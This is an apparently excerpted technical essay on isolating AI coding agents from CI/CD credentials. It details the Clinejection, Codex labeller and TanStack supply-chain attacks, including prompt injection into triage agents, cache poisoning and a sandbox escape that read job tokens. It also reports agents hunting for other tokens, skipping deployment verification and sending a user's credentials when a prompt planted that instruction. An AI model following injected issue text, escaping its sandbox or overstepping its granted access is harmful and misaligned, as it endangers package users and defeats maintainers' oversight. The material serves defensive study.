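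To verify an item, the privileged side has to compare it with something the reading side could not write. It can check a label against a fixed list, and a downloaded package against a hash in a maintainer-reviewed lock file (the list of exact dependency versions). Cached build output usually has no such reference, so the privileged side has to repeat the build to check it, which the cache was meant to avoid.

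Biba also described a looser policy, the low-water mark, which lets a program read anything but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. Chains of jobs need a similar rule, under which a job that uses an unverified item from W belongs to the reading side from then on, and everything it can write joins W. The owners repeat this until W stops growing. If W then contains a published release, the split has failed, however many jobs lie in between.

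The test finds only paths for corruption, so it would have missed disclosures such as the GitLost leak. It also depends on complete lists, and Cline and TanStack both overlooked the same item.

### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent for code editors and the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude analysed and answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The job's token allowed it to read the code and write to issues. The only stored secret directly exposed to the agent was the key for the model.

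With those permissions alone, a hijacked agent could have run up a bill and written odd comments. But the workflow ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. The nightly workflow restored installed dependencies from that cache and held publishing tokens for the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX (another index of editor extensions) and npm.

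*Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains why two apparent safeguards did not help. First, a job cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, but it can create a new one under the same name once the old one is evicted. In November 2025, GitHub began evicting old entries as soon as a repository exceeded its storage limit, rather than once a day. Second, the nightly workflow reused a cache only if its key matched a hash of the lock file. A match showed that the lock file was unchanged, but not that the cached files were the ones it described.

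The nightly tokens could also publish production releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single extension, so the token for the nightly extension also worked for the production one. npm ties its tokens to a package, and Cline published nightly and production versions of its command-line program under one package name. The production workflow restored no cache, and Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but those precautions protected only the workflow, and anyone holding a nightly token could publish from any computer without using it.

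Production fails the test under the chain rule. The nightly job reads an unverified cache, so it belongs to the reading side, and its tokens can write production releases, so those releases belong to W. Production would have passed if the owners had examined only its own workflow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately; three later attempts to reach Cline also fail |
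| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous correspondent tells Khan they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program |

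Cline's assurance of 11 February was wrong. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, explains that the team had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens but did not list the exposed one. Trying the exposed token would have shown that it still worked, and Cline now requires a test against the actual credential.

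The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source project. The program file was identical to the previous release's, and Rizwan states that no user received malicious code. The editor extensions were unaffected because Cline had replaced their tokens correctly on 9 February. Cline's controls did not limit the harm from the npm package, since whoever held the npm token could have published anything under that package name.

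Khan reproduced only the first stage of the chain, in a mirror of Cline's repository and with his own model key. Claude ran his test program in every attempt. He had used the cache technique in other disclosures, but for Cline he presents it as what an attacker could do next.

Accounts of what the real intruder did are largely inference. In the nightly runs that failed around the start of February, a clean-up step failed without any output. Khan recognised this rare fault as a trace that his own published proof-of-concept tool can leave, and concluded that someone had poisoned Cline's caches. He calls the triage agent the most obvious entrance but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it, and he only presumes that the same person published version 2.3.0. Rizwan confirms that the npm token was compromised and describes the path through the agent and the cache as one an attacker could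 take, but does not establish who took the token or when. Someone certainly stole the token, but the evidence that prompt injection was the way in is circumstantial. No other entrance has come to light.

Cline removed its AI triage workflows, stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials, and replaced the stored npm token with identity tokens. Removing the caches closes the path that the attack used to reach those credentials. The identity tokens address a separate failure, in which the stolen token still worked eight days after the team believed they had deleted it. Cline plans to limit any future AI triage to read-only work without a shell.

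### The Codex labeller and the runner's own tokens

On 11 November 2026, two researchers at the supply-chain security company Depi published an attack on OpenAI's Codex repository. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) starts from the issue labeller whose unchecked answers Wang and colleagues had already reported. Depi's software had flagged the labeller, but customers who saw the alert took it for a false positive because they could not believe Codex was vulnerable.

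Depi's attack uses the agent's ability to run commands and crosses to the privileged side through the machine the agent runs on. It does not need the labels the agent passes on.

*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, gives the fullest account of how much Depi proved. Depi demonstrated two stages, both in its own test environment. In the first, text in an issue made the agent run commands inside its sandbox. In the second, the agent got past the sandbox through debugging channels that the runner's own programs had opened in the temporary directory, and read two of the job's tokens from the memory of the process that manages the job.

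Neither token was in the agent's environment, so checking its environment variables would not have revealed them. The two-list test could have found the problem, because the agent can write to those channels and a process that holds credentials reads from them. Designers tend to treat the temporary directory as harmless scratch space, and many build tools need it. The tokens would have been safer off the machine, as in designs that put each credential behind a separate broker.

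Depi describes the remaining stages as possible. An attacker could use the stolen tokens to prepare a cache entry for a more privileged workflow that builds Codex's Rust code. In the last stage, the attacker would create a false release of Codex. When a maintainer deleted it, the deletion would trigger a workflow with access to an identity token for npm's trusted publishing.

Worty and Madder write in their introduction that the flaw "allowed us to gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the real npm package, but a few paragraphs later they call it a potential path to compromising that package. Antipov supports the weaker claim, since Depi did not confirm that it could release a malicious version of Codex. He adds that OpenAI's public configuration gave the agent a read-only sandbox, whereas Depi tested the escape in a mode that lets the agent write to the project folder. Nobody has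 shown that the escape works in a read-only sandbox.

Another reason to doubt the cache stage is that, since June, GitHub has restricted cache writes from events that outsiders can trigger, such as opening an issue. Antipov concludes that this stage depends on the workflow's exact permissions. The research does establish that a sandbox running on the same machine as the runner's management process can fail to protect that process's tokens. That matters to anyone with a similar setup, whether or not an attacker could have reached the npm package.

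Depi reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a service that handles such reports for companies, and OpenAI fixed it. According to Antipov, the public workflow now calls a language model that has no tools for running commands. The task doesn't need them, because it only involves choosing a label. OpenAI initially paid Depi $1,000 and was still considering the final amount in mid-November. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the official package, and Codex users do not need to install a fix.

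### TanStack: a careful split that left out the cache

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes on 11 May 2026. No coding agent was involved, although the attacker gave the malicious commit an invented author called "claude".

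The attack began in a workflow whose author had tried to separate privileges. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces TanStack's own account, which Tanner Linsley wrote on the day of the attack. The workflow built code from strangers' pull requests to measure how it would change the size of the libraries, then posted the result as a comment, which needs write access. The author put the build and the comment in separate jobs and noted in the workflow file that the build job should stay untrusted and have read-only permissions.

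Linsley calls this split correct in spirit but says it did not account for two facts. First, the permissions in a workflow file do not control who may save a cache, because the runner uses an internal token to save it. Second, the workflow ran on `pull_request_target`, so its cache was in the same scope as the main branch. The building job could therefore write to storage that the release workflow would later read, even though it could not write to the repository.

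The attacker needed that access only briefly. At 11:29 UTC the building job saved a 1.1-gigabyte cache entry under the name that the release workflow would look for. Two minutes later the attacker removed all edits from the pull request and closed it. Almost eight hours after that, a maintainer merged two legitimate changes from other pull requests, and each merge started the release workflow, which restored the hostile entry.

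The release workflow had permission to request an identity token because it used npm's trusted publishing. The attacker's code ran during the build and tests, took the token from the runner's memory and uploaded packages directly to npm. The workflow's publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed, and GitHub recorded both runs as failures. The packages still had valid provenance because the token came from the real release workflow on the main branch.

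Requiring a person to approve each run would probably not have stopped this attack, because the approver would have seen a harmless change that a maintainer had just merged. Separate jobs for building and publishing would have helped more by keeping the hostile code away from the identity token. The code could still have altered the packages, but the tests failed in these two runs, so a release that required passing tests would have stopped.

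Linsley writes that TanStack was lucky the tests failed, because a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours. An outside researcher reported the packages about 20 minutes after their release. TanStack had no alerts on its own publishing, and trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that GitHub's audit log does not record cache writes by default. The team could not remove most of the packages, because npm does not let owners withdraw a package that others depend on. They had to mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm to remove them.

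Meanwhile, the malware collected cloud, GitHub and SSH credentials from computers that installed the packages, and tried to infect other packages that the victims maintained. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies hit that day. Mandiant, its outside investigator, found no evidence that anyone had altered the code Grafana's users receive. According to *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a post on a personal blog about Codex, the malware also affected two OpenAI employees' devices, and OpenAI had to re-sign all its applications.

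The weakness was visible before the attack. In Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026), the company behind Depi claims that its product flagged the path on 16 April, 25 days earlier. This is a vendor's account of its own success, but finding the path only required checking whether a workflow that ran strangers' code shared a cache with one that could publish. The owners could have listed the caches used by each kind of workflow and compared the two lists. Linsley notes that Khan had documented this kind of attack in 2024.

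Linsley's account dates from the day of the attack and leaves some questions open. The team still had to check the logs to confirm, for example, whether the measuring workflow's setup step had called GitHub's cache action. That evening TanStack deleted the caches of all its repositories, restructured the workflow and pinned outside actions to exact commits. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports more lasting changes. TanStack stopped using `pull_request_target` in its pipeline, switched off all its GitHub Actions caches and those of its package manager, pnpm, and planned to use a code owners file to control changes to its workflow directory.

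### The three cases side by side

| | Clinejection | Codex | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance | Issue title, read by a triage agent (demonstrated in a mirror; inferred for the intruder) | Issue text, read by a labelling agent | Pull request, built by a workflow with no agent |
| Shared resource | Build cache; publishing tokens valid for both nightly and production releases | Temporary directory on the runner; build cache (not demonstrated) | Build cache |
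| Privilege reached | Publishing to npm | The job's tokens, in a test environment; publishing to npm only claimed | Publishing to npm |
| Result | One unauthorised release, with no malicious code | None known | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages |
| Repair | Triage agent removed; no caches in publishing workflows; identity tokens for npm | Agent replaced by a model call without command tools | Caches deleted and switched off; risky trigger removed; actions pinned |

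In the first two cases, agents made initial access easier because a stranger needed only to write an issue. After that, the agent made little difference. Once hostile code could write to the cache, a release workflow would restore the poisoned entry whether a language model or an ordinary build script had let the code in, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have protected TanStack.

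The TanStack case also shows the limits of one of Cline's repairs. After its stored npm token was stolen, Cline switched to identity tokens, which TanStack was already using when it was attacked. These tokens expire soon after the job ends, so they would have prevented a release eight days later. They do not protect against hostile code running inside the release job itself. At TanStack, such code published 84 versions in six minutes.

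### What platforms have changed about cache scope

GitHub closed the most direct path six weeks after the TanStack attack. Before then, every workflow run could write to the cache of its scope, even if a stranger had triggered it. Under the new rule, described in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a run gets read-only access if a non-collaborator can trigger the event and the run uses the default branch's cache. If such a run tries to save a cache, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues.

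This rule would have blocked the cache step at TanStack, where a fork's pull request started the run, and the one Khan described for Cline, where a new issue started it. GitHub's safer checkout default, introduced in June, would have given TanStack a second barrier because it covers the trial merge that the measuring workflow built.

Some runs can still write to the default branch's cache, including runs started by a push, by a schedule or by hand. GitHub's rule depends on who can start a run, but a run that only collaborators can start may still read text from strangers. Suppose the owners of the date-parsing library have an agent sort all new issues every night instead of one at a time. A schedule starts the run, so it can write to the cache, and a stranger's issue can hijack the agent just as easily. The same applies to an agent that a maintainer starts by hand to investigate a bug report.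 Owners of such workflows still have to use their own two lists to find the cache.

GitHub's rule also covers only GitHub's own cache, and other providers set different limits. Depot (2025), which sells faster builds, used to let every repository in an organisation read the others' cache entries. In September 2025 it limited each entry to the repository that saved it, partly so that private repositories would not share a cache with public ones. This change separates repositories, but the Cline and TanStack attack paths each ran between two workflows in a single repository.

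Other changes limit the damage after an attacker compromises a job. Linsley had complained that trusted publishing involves no review of individual releases, so any code in an authorised workflow can publish. In the same month, npm introduced staged publishing, which GitHub, npm's owner, describes as optional. The pipeline can only submit a new version, which becomes available after a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. An identity token stolen from a release job would then no longer be enough to publish. A maintainer would have had good reason to question 84 versions from two failed runs, though a single version after a normal merge might not have looked odd.

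GitHub also announced that npm version 12 would by default block installation scripts and dependencies fetched from git addresses. Cline's unauthorised release relied on an installation script, and TanStack's malware relied on both. Users can still approve scripts for packages that need them, so the change helps users who check what they approve.

### The case for release builds without a cache

Khan advised Cline not to restore caches in any workflow with access to production publishing secrets, because integrity matters more than saving a few minutes of build time. Cline followed this advice, and TanStack went further by disabling caches everywhere, including in jobs that have nothing worth stealing.

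Dropping the cache from only the release workflow adds little machine time. Suppose a cache saves four minutes per run, and a project runs its tests 300 times a week and publishes twice. Dropping the cache from releases adds eight minutes a week, and dropping it from the tests too adds another 20 hours. Cline's nightly release ran at about two in the morning UTC, so a few extra minutes would hardly have mattered.

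A cache saves more time for big compiled programs, where a full build may take an hour instead of a few minutes and would delay an urgent security fix. A build without a cache also has to download its dependencies again, so it fails if the registry is unavailable. But with a fresh download, the package manager can compare each file with the hash in the reviewed lock file, a check that restoring a folder of installed packages may bypass.

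Owners who keep the cache can restrict which runs write to it. GitHub suggests that a workflow started by a push save the cache, while less trusted runs only read it. This keeps strangers from writing to the cache, but anything the push workflow runs can still tamper with it. A test job usually installs tools that never become part of the product, such as code formatters and browser simulators. If an attacker compromises one of those tools, it can write to the cache that the next release restores, even though the release would not have installed the tool. A release built without the cache is exposed only to its own dependencies.

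A workflow may use a cache that its file doesn't mention. TanStack's measuring workflow called a shared setup action, and that action called the cache, according to Linsley's account. Owners who want a release without a cache have to read the actions that the release workflow calls, and any actions those call.

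## What practitioners find hard about the split

Building a release without a cache adds a few minutes of machine time, but developers who work with separated agents every day describe larger burdens, most of which fall on people. Some tasks need a key or a network connection that the reading side lacks, and someone has to maintain the second environment and review its output.

### Tests that need a real key

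Integration tests check that a program works with the outside services it depends on, such as a database or a payment provider, so they often need a working credential. An agent without credentials can write a test that needs them but can't run it.

One developer in the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets* has Codex write code in the cloud without the application's API keys, then runs the integration and end-to-end tests locally while Codex starts the next task. The developer first saw the missing keys as a serious limitation but now calls this division a "value-add".

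The same developer regularly merges Codex's pull requests before reviewing them, then reads and tests the changes locally. In a project that deploys every merge, this order would release code to users before anyone had read it. The review also has to come before the local tests, because a hostile patch that had no access to keys in the cloud would have access to those on the developer's machine.

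A quicker workaround is to store the key as an ordinary environment variable. According to OpenAI, these variables stay set for the whole task, unlike Codex's secrets, which are available only during setup. The tests can then run, but any other code that runs during the task can also read the key. This is reasonable if the key gives access only to a test account with a low spending limit and no customer data.

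### Upgrading a dependency

Codex's cloud service has a similar problem with downloads. By default, OpenAI cuts the agent's network connection after setup. During an upgrade, the agent may choose a new version only after the connection is cut, when it can no longer download it.

Early users had problems even without an upgrade. In *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, the agent could not download the package manager, so it could not install the dependencies the tests needed. Another user suggested installing them in the setup script. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a developer could not build or test Go projects with private dependencies because the agent had neither the network access nor the secret needed to fetch them.

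Installing dependencies beforehand works only if someone knows what each project needs. rig-research's *Agent runtime installs* (2026), an operator's notes on agents that work in customers' repositories, reports that limiting connections to fixed address ranges would break dependency installation. The operator could not build the dependencies into the agent's image because every customer's repository was different.

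Owners can instead let the agent reach the package registry. A new version's install script then runs inside the sandbox, which holds no valuable credentials. Private packages still need a credential, which a proxy outside the sandbox can add. For stricter separation, a separate job can download the packages with install scripts disabled and pass them to the agent. But if the first version doesn't work, the agent has to wait for another download, and packages that need their install scripts won't work at all.

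### Diagnosing a failed deployment

When a deployment fails, much of the evidence is on the privileged side, in the deployment log and the state of the live service. An agent that can read all of it can often find the fault faster, but it may also try to fix the fault with whatever access it has.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. With no attacker involved, one agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens, and another, after a preliminary check failed, retried a deployment with a flag that skipped verification.

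Owners can give the agent read-only access to evidence about a failure, for instance through a token that can read pipeline runs but not start or change them. This is enough when the log contains the error. If the fault depends on the state of the live service, a person has to run each query, remove secrets from the output and pass back the answer. A difficult diagnosis may take many queries.

### Building the second environment

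GitHub writes that running agents without secrets requires a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". It avoided maintaining a second set of tools for its agents by giving them a read-only view of the runner's tools. Teams that build their own split have to find a similar shortcut or maintain two sets.

Bret Fisher, who teaches pipeline automation, calls GitHub's system the only way he would feel safe adding language models to his GitHub Actions workflows (*Agentic Workflows Are Here*, 2026). He also notes that pipeline providers have no standard way to run agents safely. A team that changes provider may therefore have to design the split again. Jorijn's *GitHub Actions agentic workflows* lists further problems with GitHub's version, including no Windows runners, trouble with narrowly scoped tokens in organisations' repositories, and unpredictable running costs.

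Stronger isolation can also make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which ran entirely inside a virtual machine. Any failure during the machine's startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside the machine and left only code execution inside, so that the agent could still respond and help with the fault. Customers' security teams also found that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring.

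### Micah Lee's sandboxes

A single developer can build a workable split from existing tools. In *Sandboxing coding agents* (August 2026), Micah Lee describes running several agents at once with Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in its own isolated environment.

For each project, Lee creates a GitHub token that covers only that repository. The token can write to the code, issues and pull requests, and can read pipeline runs. He makes a separate clone (a working copy of the repository) for each agent so the agents don't overwrite each other's files. He gives each clone its own sandbox.

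Micah Lee's agents sign their commits with a key that Lee uses for nothing else. A small program outside the sandbox holds the key and returns signatures on request, much as OpenSSH's monitor does. Lee registered the key with GitHub for signing only, so it can't be used to log in. The commits name "Micah Lee (agent)" as their author.

In Lee's test, the agent took 30 seconds to edit a file, sign a commit and open a pull request, without asking for permission. He then reviewed and merged it.

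Lee admits that this was "a lot of setup", though he has to do most of it only once per project. If an organisation owns the repository, one of its administrators must approve the token. He also has to update the agent inside each new sandbox and unlock the signing key before he starts work. He had to depart from Docker's documentation, which tells users to set one GitHub credential for all sandboxes. Lee warns that a shared credential would give every agent access to his whole GitHub account.

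The split protects Lee's other repositories better than the one the agent works on. The token can write to the code, so only a branch rule would stop a hijacked agent from pushing to the default branch. The token also belongs to Lee's account, so he counts as the author of the agent's pull requests and could not give a required approval himself. But he did not give the token permission to edit workflow files, which blocks the quickest way to reach the project's other privileges.

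### Agents that inherit a developer's account

Without privilege separation, an agent on a workstation can usually read whatever its user can read. In a February 2026 test, a researcher on Anthropic's internal red team persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt listed ordinary setup steps, with an instruction hidden among them to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a model trained to follow its user had little reason to refuse. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have helped.

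In *RFC-AI-0002*, Jarek Potiuk (2026) proposes such limits for Apache Software Foundation projects that handle sensitive material, such as reports of undisclosed security flaws. Apache Magpie, a foundation project that builds tools for maintainers, has implemented them. Potiuk is unusually frank about each measure's drawbacks and gaps.

| Measure | Purpose | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start the agent with a clean set of environment variables | Stops the agent from inheriting keys | Tools that relied on those keys stop working until the developer passes one in for that session |
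| Sandbox the agent's commands | Hides most of the home directory | Developers on Linux have to install and update extra system packages |
| Block the agent's own tools from credential files | Covers tools that the sandbox doesn't | Command rules check only the first command in a chain, so on macOS a later one can reach any server |
| Ask before any change that other people will see | Stops unwanted pushes and comments | Too many prompts make people careless |

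The sandbox can also interfere with ordinary work. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* describes pushes that fail because git inside the sandbox cannot reach the program that holds the developer's SSH key, even though the key works outside it.

Potiuk calls a virtual machine or container the strongest isolation, but he rejected it as the starting point because developers could no longer edit files directly in their own editor or use the credentials stored on their computer. Lee accepted that inconvenience and works through separate clones and pull requests.

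Potiuk's design keeps more of the usual workflow but leaves more that the agent could access. GitHub's command-line tool can read the developer's token inside the sandbox. A rule stops the agent's file-reading tool from opening the file that holds the token, but another command that the agent writes may still be able to read it.

The setup also needs upkeep, because the project's settings, the system packages and each developer's copies of the scripts go out of date at different times. Potiuk recommends checking them about once a month or after every Claude Code upgrade, since an upgrade could allow a previously blocked action without anyone noticing.

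### How carefully people answer prompts

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change, command and network request. Anthropic saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks. In its usage data, people approved about 93% of prompts, rising to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless. To test this, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

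The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers are with their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a language model that classifies each action. Still, the results are poor enough that nobody should rely on a stream of prompts as a second check.

Sandboxing reduces prompts because commands that stay within the boundary don't need approval. Anthropic measured 84% fewer prompts in its own use. At that rate, a session with 100 prompts would have 16, well below the point where the testers did worst. But even early in their sessions, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

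People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous. Even so, the difference favours a split where people make one decision at the hand-over instead of being interrupted at every step.

Magpie's first configuration required approval for every call to GitHub's command-line tool, even calls that only read an issue, so a pass through thirty issue trackers could produce a hundred prompts. Potiuk then listed the commands that write individually and built two separate programs, one read-only and one that can write. The agent can now read unattended and needs approval only to write. This approach requires someone to define every permitted operation in advance, which is practical for issue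 trackers but less so for open-ended coding.

Potiuk suggests signing with a hardware key that the developer must touch. Each touch allows signing for 15 seconds so that the developer can sign a series of commits without touching it again, but a hijacked agent could also sign something in that time.

Auto mode removes the person from most of these decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test that Anthropic described, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of important infrastructure.

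### Review load at one company

Somebody still has to review the agent's patches, however few prompts it produces. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

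| | Earlier level | Later level |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment in the review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The first row shows an increase of 2.09 times between early 2025 and April 2026, but not all of it came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate of the effect is 1.46 times. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

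The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The shares in the table understate the growth in pull requests without formal human review because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 had no such review. In the later period there were about 310, and 99 of them (32%) had none, about nine times as many.

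The company's rates of reverted changes stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Flat revert rates are weak evidence about security, because developers revert a change only after they notice a problem, and a good backdoor causes no visible problem. The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools and an unusually strong push to use them, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound. They did not study privilege separation, but a split that relies on review before merging would depend on these same reviewers for its most important check.

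Many pull requests in public projects also have no recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found none for 61.38% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so neither figure measures how much code went unread.

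A comparison across 224 organisations suggests that AI is not the only reason pull requests go without human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests written without AI, and that the median gap in review rates between pull requests written with and without AI was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive contributors may account for it.

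He et al. advise companies to set targets for review coverage and depth, and to decide in advance which changes may skip review. In a separated pipeline, reviewers who prioritize the files that a job with credentials will run have less attention left for other code, including code that will reach users.

### Who looks after the privileged side

In a large company, a platform or security team can own the credentials and the rules for using them. It can enforce settings centrally, but developers then have to wait for it to approve new tokens or network destinations. In a small project, one maintainer often writes the code, runs the agent and holds the publishing keys.

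Small projects can rely on a hosting platform's built-in split, as Fisher does, or copy a tested configuration. Potiuk offers a guided installation in which the agent sets up its own restrictions and asks before each sensitive change. This is convenient, but the agent should not be the only one to check the result. Potiuk's instructions include three checks that a maintainer without security training can run in a minute. They try to read a cloud credential file, print a cloud key and contact an unlisted website, and all three attempts should fail.

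Members of larger groups also disagree about central ownership. Potiuk leaves open whether the Apache Software Foundation should keep one list of approved tool versions or let each project keep its own. A single list would ensure everyone waits before adopting a new release, but the projects would have to coordinate their upgrades.

Whoever owns the split also has to handle exceptions. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs its own configuration. Users find it quicker to grant broad permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter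 of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Each exception may have been sensible when someone made it. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes how permission fatigue slowed his team, particularly in work across several repositories. Anthropic says the fatigue was also pushing Gusto's engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but it fits the wider figures.

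Potiuk's setup shows a red warning when the agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox, and the developer decides whether to allow it. He chose not to block these exceptions completely because he expects that developers would then disable the warning as well. Exceptions that expire are easier to control. Potiuk's developers pass in a credential for one session at a time, and Lee sets an expiry date on his tokens. A permanent credential remains until someone removes it, and Cline's team deleted the wrong one when they tried to do this.

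### When the split may cost more than it saves

Potiuk considers the default access acceptable for projects that contain only ordinary source code, and suggests they "may reasonably defer" the setup. Part of the reason is time. Suppose a split takes eight hours to build and an hour a month to maintain, or 20 hours in the first year. If repairing a compromise would take the owner 40 hours, the split saves as much time as it takes that year only if it lowers the chance of a compromise by at least 50 percentage points, and few hobby projects face that much risk.

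The defences also block some legitimate work. Jing's full system refused 11.1% of normal tasks, and the strictest combination that Isbarov and colleagues tested prevented two of five harmless review tasks. Developers who get little from the agent as a result may stop using it or the split.

The split is easier to justify when a compromise would also harm other people. If the same owner can publish a package that 1,000 developers install, and each would need two hours to replace their credentials, a compromise would take 2,000 hours of their time in addition to the owner's 40. Lowering the chance of a compromise by one percentage point is then enough to justify the 20 hours. Nobody has measured these chances for ordinary projects, so owners have to guess.

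A repository's risk also depends on what the agent can access outside it. A practice project with no users and no secrets is still dangerous to open with an agent that can read the developer's cloud keys or publish their other packages. The project hardly needs a separate signing service or a second reviewer, but the agent should still run in a sandbox with a token limited to that repository. The owner should reconsider these lighter controls when the project starts to publish releases automatically, because the agent's merges can then reach other people's computers.
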